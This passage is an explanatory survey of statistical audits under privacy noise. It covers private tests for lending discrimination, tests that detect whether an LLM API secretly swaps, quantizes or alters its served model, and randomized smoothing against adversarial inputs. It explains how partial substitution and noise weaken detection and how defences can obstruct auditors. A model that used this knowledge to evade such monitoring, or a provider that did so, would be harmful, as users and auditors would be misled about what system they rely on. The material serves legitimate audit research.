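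Recent work has found similar patterns in harder comparisons. For two groups' survival curves, which describe how long people go before some event, *Differentially private hypothesis testing in survival analysis* (2026) gives a smallest detectable difference of order 1/√n + 1/(nε) for equal groups, up to logarithmic factors. That is the coin formula again, solved for the gap. Comparing whole distributions without assuming their shape is more expensive, and *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* (2026) finds that the cost is the largest of four terms. For one variable, the lowest integer smoothness and a separation of 0.1, the noiseless term is about 316, and privacy does not overtake it until ε falls to about 0.06. (These formulas leave out constants, so they are useful for finding the crossover and not for planning a sample.)

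### Private tests for scores and amounts

Many audits concern interest rates, credit limits or risk scores, where one person can change a total by a lot. The company then has to bound each person's influence before adding noise, and the bounds it chooses affect how much the auditor learns.

The fixed clamp described above has the right order of sample complexity but wastes some of the data. Chen, Pasupathy and Awan (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* that a fixed clamp which merges outcomes with different scores lowers the test's efficiency, however large the sample. Their alternative uses a small part of the privacy budget for a noisy binary search that finds values near the two ends of the data. It clamps only what lies outside these values, averages the rest and adds Gaussian noise. As n grows, the ratio of the sample size this test needs to the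 sample size the best non-private test needs tends to one.

Simulations at ordinary sample sizes matter more for an audit. With 100 to 3,200 observations and Gaussian privacy parameters of 0.5, 1 and 2, the test usually had the highest power of the private methods. For detecting a shift in normally distributed data, it had the highest power from 200 observations onwards, though an older method did slightly better at 100. When the shift could go either way and the data followed a logistic distribution, its power came close to that of the non-private test from about 800 observations. The proofs assume scores with a continuous distribution and thin tails. Approval counts don't meet this assumption, but they don't need to, because one person can change a count by at most one.

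When no private version of a test exists, the auditor can use the generic method in *The Test of Tests* (Kazan, Shi and colleagues, 2023). It splits the records into subsets, runs the ordinary test on each, and adds noise to the number of subsets in which the test rejects. One person can change the result in only one subset. To match an ordinary test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the method needs at most 5 times as much data at ε = 1 and 44 times as much at ε = 0.1. For the lender, that would be up to 1,950 and 17,100 applicants per group, compared with 397 and 790 for noisy counts.

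These multipliers are upper bounds, and tuning the method to a particular test can lower them. In one comparison, the generic method reached 80% power with 65 observations, while a specialized test with better asymptotic theory needed 6,500. But the generic method unavoidably multiplies the required sample size by about 1/ε. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (2026) notes that the known ways to avoid this increase require detailed knowledge of the data's distribution, which an outside auditor may not have.

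Only someone with the exact records can run any of these tests. If the company runs them, the auditor has to trust the company's code as well as its noise.

### Local noise multiplies the bill

Randomized response leaves each decision unchanged with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so a true approval rate of p becomes a reported rate of

(p·e^ε + (1 − p))/(1 + e^ε) = (1 + p(e^ε − 1))/(1 + e^ε)

Subtract one group's reported rate from the other's and the constant cancels. The reported gap is the true gap multiplied by

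(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 this factor is 0.462, so rates of 45% and 55% become 47.7% and 52.3%. The reported gap is 4.62 points and the variance is 0.499/n, which gives n = 2.80² × 0.499/0.0462², or about 1,830 applicants per group. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 0.05. The logged rates are then 49.75% and 50.25%, and the auditor needs about 157,000 applicants per group to tell them apart.

| ε | Applicants per group, central noise | Applicants per group, randomized response |
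|---|---|---|
| No noise | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 390 | 400 |
| 2 | 391 | 673 |
| 1 | 397 | 1,830 |
| 0.5 | 419 | 6,540 |
| 0.1 | 790 | 157,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,800 | 15.7 million |

Dividing the observed gap by the same factor corrects the estimate but doesn't reduce the required sample, because it scales up the random error equally. Local noise raises the required sample by about the same proportion for small gaps as for large ones, whereas central noise raises it proportionally less for small gaps. At ε = 0.1, randomized response multiplies the sample by about 400 whether the gap is ten points or one.

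The company cannot fix this by choosing a cleverer local mechanism at the same ε. *Sort, Partition, Randomize* (Ghazi, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) shows that no local mechanism preserves more than a fraction (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) of the total variation distance, and that randomized response preserves exactly this much. For decisions with more than two outcomes, the paper also shows how to design the most informative noise for a given test. The company sorts the outcomes by how strongly they favour one hypothesis, groups neighbouring outcomes into blocks, and applies randomized response to the block labels. The paper's algorithm finds the best blocks quickly even for 100 outcomes, where an earlier method would have needed a linear program with 2¹⁰⁰ variables. But the design requires knowing both hypotheses in advance, so a company that chooses its noise before the auditor chooses a question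 may obscure the distinction the auditor needs.

Pensia, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints*, worked out how the cost changes over the whole range of ε. For yes/no outcomes, it has three regimes:

| Range of ε | Order of the number of observations |
|---|---|
| ε up to 1 | 1/(ε²·TV²) |
| ε above 1, with e^ε up to H²/TV² | 1/(e^ε·TV²) |
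| e^ε above H²/TV² | 1/H² |

The ε² arises because noise multiplies the gap the auditor must detect by about ε/2 when ε is small. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed, so halving a small ε has about the same effect. Once e^ε exceeds about H²/TV², privacy noise increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor.

For rates of 45% and 55%, H² and TV² differ only by a factor of two, so there is no middle regime and the number of samples needed falls quickly once ε passes 1. For the model that should approve nothing, the threshold is at about ε = 4. At ε = 1, 27% of its rejections appear in the log as approvals, and detecting a 1% violation rate takes about 57,000 applications, compared with 161 without noise. At ε = 5, it takes several hundred.

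With three outcomes, weakening the privacy guarantee can be nearly useless to the auditor. Pensia and colleagues use an example like the model that starts referring a few applicants to manual review. Without noise, nearly all the evidence is in the rare outcome, but local noise creates so many false referrals that the auditor has to rely on the small shift in approvals instead. Raising ε doesn't help much until false referrals are rare enough that the number of referrals reveals more than the shift in approvals does. For one pair of distributions they plot, with TV = 10⁻⁵ and H² = 10⁻⁸, the number of samples needed hardly changes as ε rises from a few to about 14, and comes near the number needed without noise only around 18. For a yes/no pair with the same two distances, that happens at about 4.6. At ε = 14 the guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 1.2 million, so the company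 would have given up essentially all of its formal protection before the auditor gained much.

Stricter standards of proof raise all of these numbers. If the auditor can accept only one false alarm in 1,000, the running example needs about 850 applicants per group without noise and 4,000 with randomized response at ε = 1. Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* that, for a fixed power and a very small false-alarm rate a, the required sample size is close to ln(1/a)/D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation when the effect is real. The formula also works for locally randomized answers if D is calculated from the distributions of answers after randomization.

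In some audits without privacy noise, a stricter limit on false alarms requires no extra samples. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, consider a coin that either never lands heads or does so occasionally. A single head is conclusive, so reducing false alarms doesn't require more tosses, although reducing missed detections does. Under randomized response, a compliant model also produces apparent violations, so reducing false alarms requires more samples too.

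### Asking the same question again

If the company draws fresh noise for every answer, averaging repeated answers reduces the noise but is usually a poor use of the privacy budget. Suppose the lender allows a total ε of 1 for its approval counts. Averaging ten answers at ε = 0.1 leaves noise with a standard deviation of 4.5 people, compared with 1.4 for a single answer at ε = 1. With Gaussian noise and Gaussian accounting, averaging loses no accuracy, because the squares of the privacy parameters add up. The average of ten noisier answers is then exactly as accurate as one less noisy answer with the same total.

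Splitting the privacy budget is also wasteful under local noise. If the lender randomizes each applicant's decision ten times at ε = 0.1, the auditor needs about 16,000 applicants per group, compared with 1,830 for a single answer at ε = 1. *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025) argues more generally that when the required sample grows as 1/ε², dividing a fixed budget among several messages is worse for the tester than sending one. Adding more answers at ε = 0.1 each does eventually work, but reducing the requirement to 780 applicants per group takes about 400 answers per applicant, which brings the total privacy loss to ε = 40.

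Repetition also does not reduce sampling error. An auditor who removes all the noise from the records of 100 applicants per group still has too few applicants to detect a ten-point gap reliably.

A company can instead draw the noise once, store it, and return the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats the query. Repeating the query then reveals nothing new, so it causes no further privacy loss. But repeats can mislead an auditor who estimates the noise from how much the answers vary, because ten identical answers appear to have no noise when they all contain the same error. Noise-aware inference avoids this mistake. New applicants still help, because each brings a new decision and a new draw of noise. Rewording a query may also help if the company stores noise by the exact wording, but the reworded query is then a new query, and the company should count it against the privacy budget.

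With fresh noise, a query budget caps the number of answers the auditor can average, and with stored noise it caps the number of different cases the auditor can examine. Suppose the auditor may see 5,000 decisions per group, at approval rates near 50%. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power is 2.8 percentage points without noise and 3.0 points with central noise at ε = 0.1. With randomized response it is 6.1 points at ε = 1 and 56 points at ε = 0.1. The same limit applies without a query budget if the lender has only 5,000 applicants in each group, and the auditor then cannot get a larger sample.

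## Detecting that a served model has changed

An auditor can't tell whether a company still serves the language model they approved by asking the same question again and comparing the answers. Most services would give two different answers even if the model had not changed and no noise had been added for privacy.

Served models sometimes change without announcement. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Companies that host other developers' models also have a financial reason to alter them, because storing a model's weights with fewer bits (*quantization*) makes it cheaper to run, though it slightly changes the model's answers.

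### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score ℓ, and the service draws a token with probability proportional to e^(ℓ/T), where T is the *temperature*. At T = 1, a token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely. At T = 0 the service always takes the top token. A single different token early in an answer can change everything after it, because the model continues from what it has already written. (The DP lottery for film recommendations has the same form, but ordinary sampling carries no privacy guarantee unless the company also limits how far one person's record can move the scores.)

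Setting T = 0 does not remove all randomness. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. These small differences can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt sent 1,000 times at T = 0. Special software can prevent this on fixed hardware, but providers use many kinds of chips and software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared services' answers to 100 prompts at T = 0 with those of the researchers' own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

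Providers choose their own temperatures, hidden instructions and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. An auditor who compares distributions of answers therefore has to decide which differences to count as a change.

### Model equality testing

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor chooses prompts and collects answers from the service and from a reference, which can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages as prompts and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. In the main experiments, they used 250 answers from each source, an average of ten per prompt.

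The next step is to measure how far apart the two sets are. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they contain the same token. This count is the *kernel*, a measure of similarity. The distance is

(average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Statisticians call this distance the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). If both sides serve the same model, answers are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose each answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", and the reference returns "yes" 60% of the time but the service only 50%. The average similarity is 0.52 within the reference set, 0.50 within the service's set and 0.50 across the two. The distance is therefore 0.02, which equals the sum of the squared differences in probability,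 0.1² for "yes" and 0.1² for "no".

For longer answers, the distance adds up these squared differences over all positions, so it can miss differences in which words appear together. For example, if one model writes "red car" or "blue boat" and another writes "red boat" or "blue car", each half the time, the distance is zero. Kernels that detect such differences exist, but they had less power with small samples.

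Finally, the auditor must estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce. In a *permutation test*, the auditor pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets of the same sizes, and computes the distance again. The auditor repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and checks how often a shuffled distance was at least as large as the real one. If this happened less than 5% of the time, the auditor concludes that the models differ, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

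In simulations with five models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. It could hardly detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Power was above 50% after a single pass over 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar each. It flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. A flag shows only that the answers have a different distribution, which could come from quantization, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting.

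Cai and colleagues re-examined the test in 2025 and found it much weaker. On smaller models, its power against an 8-bit version stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the false-alarm rate, even when every answer came from the altered model. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit versions, but they averaged over models, which can hide failures on particular ones. Other methods that use only text also performed poorly. Classifiers for distinguishing quantized models from the originals were right about half the time, and on a standard knowledge benchmark, the original Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

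### When only a share of the answers comes from another model

On larger models, Cai and colleagues found that the test worked better when every answer came from the 8-bit version. When only 20% did, its power fell to about 5%, no better than guessing.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes such a service as a mixture. If a substitute R serves a share q of the answers and the claimed model P serves the rest, the auditor sees the distribution

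(1 − q)P + qR

Every difference in probability between the service and the reference is therefore q times as large as it would be under full substitution. The MMD squares these differences, so it is q² times as large. An auditor trying to detect a small shift in probabilities amid sampling error needs about 1/q² times as many samples.

For example, suppose the auditor asks for a number from 1 to 10. The claimed model answers 7 half the time, and the substitute does so 70% of the time. The auditor has a large stored sample from the claimed model and wants a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the substitute. This takes about 47 answers if the substitute handles every request, about 1,900 if it handles 16% of them, as in the Anthropic bugs, and about 4,900 if it handles 10%.

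The factor of 1/q² is a worst case. If the substitute sometimes writes things that the claimed model never would, one such answer is enough to detect it, and the number of requests needed grows only as 1/q. If every answer from the substitute were one the claimed model would never write, 16 requests would give an 80% chance of catching a substitute that answers 10% of them, though real models are rarely that distinctive.

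### Newer tests

The *rank-based uniformity test* requires only one answer per prompt from the service, but many from the auditor's own copy of the claimed model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) generate 100 answers per prompt with their copy. They score each answer, including the service's, by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens its tokens tend to be, then find where the service's score falls among the other 100. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall at any position. Over 100 prompts, a standard test checks whether the positions are spread evenly.

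Zhu and colleagues averaged power over all values of q from 0 to 1. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test no better than chance would score about 0.05. Their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, higher than MMD each time. For 8-bit versions, it scored 0.05 on two of the models and 0.13 on the third, which supports Cai and colleagues' finding that mild quantization is very hard to detect from text.

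Zhu and colleagues also ran the unchanged models on a different type of chip. The rank test flagged them 6% to 9% of the time, and MMD flagged them 8% to 14% of the time, although the target for both was 5%. One commercial service failed the MMD test every time because it left out the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, it failed 21% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues instead look for prompts on which a tiny change in the model has a large effect. They send very short random prompts three times each at T = 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. On these *border inputs*, two tokens have practically the same score. Suppose a small update raises one of these scores by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice. At T = 0.01 it goes to 73%, and at T = 0.001 to nearly 100%. On a prompt where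 one token scores clearly higher than the rest, the same update doesn't change the output at low temperature.

After storing 50 answers to each of five border inputs, the auditor needs only 15 requests per check and no copy of the model. In tests on nine open models, the method scored 0.9, meaning that a changed model looked more different than an unchanged one 90% of the time. MMD scored 0.61 at the same cost. The method scored 0.87 even for models changed by a single step of fine-tuning. With only one border input and three requests, an unchanged model would give the same token three times in a row, and so appear to have changed, 25% of the time. The auditor reduces these false alarms by averaging over several border inputs.

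In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. In a larger survey, only 78% of 131 endpoints had at least one usable border input, and two endpoints hid the start of the model's reasoning, so the first token was not visible.

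Such sensitivity is a drawback if the auditor wants to ignore harmless settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test against a range of honest services. They use a copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is compared with what that model would typically write. They then find the temperature that makes the batch as a whole look normal, which absorbs most of the effect of unknown settings, and count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. To set the threshold for this count, they run the same procedure on the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and take the highest threshold that any configuration needs for a 5% false-alarm rate.

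For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was seven standout answers out of 200. If another model serves 10% of the requests, it writes about 20 of the 200 answers, and enough of these have to stand out to bring the total to eight. Power at this share was 100% when the substitute was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but 33% when it was the previous Qwen release, which writes similarly. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the 33% to 62%. With 200 requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. It was zero for one deployment of the previous Qwen release on long answers, and sending more requests did not raise it.

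These results also fit the 1/q² rule fairly well. When the substitute was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative of the claimed model, halving the share from 10% to 5% took four times as many requests to reach about the same power on short answers (47% with 100 requests at 10%, and 49% with 400 requests at 5%).

On 26 honest commercial endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. But when Mei and colleagues left settings that penalize repetition out of the configurations they included, the rate for the model developer's own service rose to 27%. Under the full range of configurations, adapted versions of the rank test and MMD detected none of the 10% substitutions on short answers. That comparison puts the older tests at a disadvantage, because Gao and Zhu and their colleagues designed them for a reference with known settings.

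All of these methods except Chauvin's usually need the model's weights or a trusted copy. For closed models, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the developer's official service as the reference. They audit *relays*, which are companies that resell access to that service. They ask five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or a colour, and store 1,000 official answers to each. An audit collects 50 answers per question from the relay, compares their frequencies with the official ones using a chi-squared test for each question, and combines the five results. An audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced.

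The researchers tested 16 recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of claimed model and full substitute. Nearly every combination produced strong evidence of a difference. For the four claimed models examined in more detail, the audit gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. But that average covers one case where the claimed model was served and 15 where another model replaced it, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. Changes to hidden instructions or sampling settings can also trigger a flag when the model is the same.

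The measures of power in this table differ, so they do not give a ranking:

| Test | What the auditor needs besides the service's text | Requests per check | Power | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a reference | 250 | Median 77% against quantization and watermarks | Set at 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | The model's weights | 100 | 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit versions, 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit, averaged over all shares | 6–9% on a different chip |
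| Chauvin and colleagues | Earlier answers from the same service | 15 | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time | Depends on the threshold |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, at a 10% share | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |
| Miao and colleagues | Answers from the official service | 250 | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for four models, full substitution only | Set at 5% |

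An auditor can sometimes do without a reference by comparing the service with itself. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, do this for *reasoning effort*, a setting that makes a model think for longer and costs the user more. They send the same puzzle at the paid setting and at a lower one, in random order, and see which answer is better. If the service runs both at the same effort, each is equally likely to win, so the paid one has a 0.8% chance of winning seven times in a row. Their null hypothesis is that the service has not delivered the paid effort, so the burden of proof lies with the company. They could certify 20 of 27 models, and wrongly certified 3.7% of services that had lowered the effort.

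### Hidden token probabilities

Much of this effort goes into estimating probabilities that the service has already computed. In the example with the number 7, the auditor needs about 4,900 answers to notice a permanent shift from 50% to 52%. If the service returned the probability with its answer, the auditor could see the shift after one request, apart from small differences due to hardware. If a substitute gave 10% of the answers, those would come with its probability and the rest with the original's.

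Services often return only the most likely tokens, which can leave out the evidence of a substitution. When Mei and colleagues scored long Qwen answers using only the claimed model's 20 most likely tokens at each position, the power to detect a substitute with a 10% share fell from 69% to 8%. The tokens that reveal a substitute are those that are unlikely under the claimed model, and these are usually outside the top 20. The restriction made no difference on short answers.

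Access to token probabilities seems to have shrunk. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI and DeepSeek as returning probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Google's Vertex AI for the top five, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models did return logprobs with reasoning turned off. A user on Google's forum reports the same loss in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, although the feature still worked for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

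These user reports describe models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced with GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they do not establish what the leading services return in late 2026. The 2025 entries for Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral may also be out of date. An auditor should check each model separately and plan for an audit based on text alone.

### Replaying the randomness with a shared seed

An auditor who knows the random numbers behind an answer doesn't have to estimate a distribution at all. Services commonly sample by adding a random number g to each token's score and choosing the token with the largest

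ℓ + T·g

If g is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the sampling probabilities described earlier. A *seed*, the starting number for the random number generator, fixes every g in advance.

The method in *DiFR* replays a service's choices. The verifier receives the prompt, the answer and the seed, and runs a trusted copy of the model over the whole text in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the verifier works out which token the service should have chosen. Over 98% of tokens match when the service is honest. Where a token doesn't match, the verifier measures how far it fell short of the expected one. A tiny shortfall is probably a rounding difference, but a large one points to different weights, settings or random numbers. The verifier then averages the shortfalls over many tokens.

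Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish 4-bit versions of a model from correct ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of one long answer. Detecting a subtler change, 8-bit compression of the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Without the seed, the verifier can still check how likely each token was, but needs five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization. One model was harder to check when the service and the verifier used different chips, and the standard score then could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

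The method requires the weights, so outsiders can use it only for open models. The provider also has to disclose its sampling procedure and let users set the seed. At temperature 0 (T = 0), sampling involves no randomness, so anyone with the weights can check an open model without a seed. But this checks only the answers the service gives at T = 0.

### What deliberate privacy noise would add

These experiments measured the effects of sampling, rounding and providers' settings. None of them added noise for privacy, so what follows is calculation and inference.

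Suppose the company in the number example applies randomized response to whether the answer was 7. At ε = 1, this multiplies the difference between the models by 0.462, on top of the factor q:

| Share served by the substitute | No added noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47 answers | 230 | 19,600 |
| 10% | 4,900 answers | 22,900 | 2 million |

The costs multiply, so a moderate amount of noise and a small share can together make an affordable audit unrealistic.

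Privacy noise would remove much of the advantage of border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are tied. Without noise, an auditor who sees the same token six times in a row can conclude that the tie is gone, with a 3% false-alarm rate. If the company applied randomized response to the two tokens at ε = 1, a token that the model now always picks would appear only 73% of the time, and the auditor would need about 35 answers instead of six. At ε = 0.1, the auditor would need about 3,100.

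A change in the noise level can look like a change of model. If the company starts adding noise between March and June, the distribution of answers changes even though the weights do not. The auditor can avoid a false alarm by adding the same noise to the reference answers, but only if they know the noise distribution. Otherwise they have to allow for every plausible noise level, and the experiments with temperature suggest that this could make real changes much harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues stopped adjusting for temperature and instead raised the threshold to cover all honest settings, power against a 10% share fell to zero in three of their four main comparisons.

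Noise added during training causes a different problem, because training twice on the same data with the same procedure gives different models. A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning would probably also flag a model that the company had honestly retrained, and an auditor could not tell from the flag whether the company had changed anything else.

A company could in principle make privacy noise replayable as well, by sharing the seed used to generate it. But anyone who can replay the noise can subtract it, so the company would have to trust the verifier with the exact answers that the noise protects.

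## Noise added for robustness and against model copying

Companies also randomize or alter outputs to protect the model itself. Small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a classifier. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. Competitors can train a copy of a model on its answers. Auditors often have to use similar methods to these attackers, such as changing one detail of an input or sending thousands of similar queries, so defences against attacks can also obstruct audits.

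### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* protects a classifier against small changes an attacker makes to its input. The company makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is usually much larger than the attacker's change and masks its effect.

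In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how large a change the majority answer can withstand. Suppose the classifier gives its most common answer on a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B. Then the majority answer stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The formula holds for any classifier, and nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

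This protection reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images. It was provably right on 49% under any change of length up to 0.5, which is enough to alter one pixel by half its range. Protection up to length 3 required four times as much noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 44%, and the classifier was provably right on 12% under changes up to that length.

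The company can only estimate p_A by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) notes that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With 100 copies and the same error rate, the company could certify only that p_A is above 93%, even if every copy received the same label. That limits the certified radius to 0.75 at σ = 0.5.

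The idea came from differential privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If a randomized scoring function is ε-DP for small changes to the pixels, those changes can't move its average scores far. The top label stays the same under such changes if its average score is more than e^(2ε) times that of any other label, or 7.4 times at ε = 1. Cohen and colleagues replaced the DP inequality with an exact analysis of Gaussian noise and could guarantee the label against larger changes. These guarantees apply to the input being classified and do not protect the people in the training data.

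### Two nearly identical profiles

In a *paired-profile test*, an auditor submits two applications that differ in one detail, such as a postcode that suggests the applicant's ethnicity, and compares the answers. An attacker also compares answers to nearly identical inputs, so noise that stops the attack also limits the test.

Suppose the lender adds Gaussian noise to each profile once and returns the classifier's answer. Two profiles at distance d become two normal distributions whose centres are d/σ standard deviations apart, and whatever the classifier does next is post-processing. This is the Gaussian trade-off curve from the section on two versions, with μ = d/σ. From one answer, an auditor could therefore tell which profile went in with power at most

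Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + d/σ)

For d = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cap is 13%. When n answers each have fresh noise, d/σ becomes √n·d/σ, so 25 answers raise the cap to 80%.

The auditor already knows which profile they sent, but the cap also limits how differently the noisy classifier can treat the two. In this example, if it approves one profile 40% of the time, it can approve the other at most 60% of the time. Detecting even this largest possible gap takes about 38 answers if the auditor knows one of the approval rates, and about 76 per profile if they have to estimate both. (A yes/no answer loses some of the information that the figure of 25 assumes.)

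The distance d depends on how the lender encodes a profile. If the lender records sex as 0 or 1, switching it gives d = 1, and the cap for a single answer is 64%. If the lender adds no noise to that field, there is no cap. An auditor needs to know the encoding as well as σ.

Input noise reduces unequal treatment if it affects the decisions themselves (decision noise) and hides it if it affects only what the auditor sees (reporting noise). Suppose a lender's classifier approves everyone on one side of a line and rejects everyone else, and two profiles lie on opposite sides of the line, each 0.125 from it. Without noise, the classifier approves one and rejects the other, a gap of 100 percentage points in approval rates. If the lender decides each application from one noisy run, it approves the two profiles 60% and 40% of the time, so the noise cuts the gap to 20 points. If the lender uses the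 exact classifier for applicants and adds noise only to the auditor's queries, applicants still face the 100-point gap, but the auditor measures a gap of 20.

A majority vote over many noisy runs restores the gap between the two profiles. With 1,000 runs per vote, a profile approved in 60% of runs is almost certain to be approved and one approved in 40% is almost certain to be rejected, so an auditor can see the gap with one query per profile. Smoothing guarantees the same decision for both profiles only if the certified radius around one of them is larger than the distance between them. Here the radius is 0.125 and the distance is 0.25, so the guarantee does not apply. A profile approved in 90% of noisy runs has a radius of 0.64, so every profile within that distance gets the same majority decision.

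If the noise affects only the auditor's queries, the auditor cannot correct for it by knowing σ alone. With randomized response, the auditor divides the observed gap by a known factor. Input noise instead averages the classifier's answers over profiles near the one submitted, so a classifier that approves both exact profiles could still produce the 60/40 split.

Some researchers have adapted smoothing for *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people get similar outcomes. Cohen and colleagues' method does not ensure this, because the certified radius can be large for one person and almost zero for another. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) modifies the smoothing so that the same limit applies everywhere. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) uses a generative model to define who counts as similar to a given person, then certifies that all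 of them receive the same decision, with a chance of error that the user sets. One such certificate could replace many paired tests, though its value depends on whether the auditor accepts the definition of "similar".

A model can treat similar inputs equally and still treat groups very differently. When *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) applied randomized smoothing to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, errors stayed high for cats and dogs and relatively low for cars and ships. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses the certified radii to measure such differences. If one group's radii are typically smaller, small changes in the data can more easily flip decisions about its members. To calculate the radii, an auditor needs the vote shares, which the company may not want to release.

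### Noise, rounding and withheld scores

A score contains more information than a decision. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 might both lead to approval, but a copier who trains on them learns how close each applicant was to rejection. An attacker who wants to fool the model can change an input slightly, watch the score and keep the changes that move it in the right direction. Companies therefore add noise to scores, round them or withhold them. Auditors use the same outputs:

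| Defence | What it makes harder | Audit measurements it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on scores | Training a copy on them, finding inputs that fool the model | Score gaps between paired profiles, calibration (such as whether 70% of applicants scored 0.7 repay) |
| Rounding | Following small changes in a score | Score gaps smaller than the rounding step |
| Withheld scores or token probabilities | Any attack that needs more than the final answer | Calibration, loss-based deletion checks, quick tests for changed models |
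| Altered text | Training a language model on the answers | Comparisons of answers over time |
| Hidden or summarized reasoning | Training on the steps behind an answer | Checks on how the model reached a decision |

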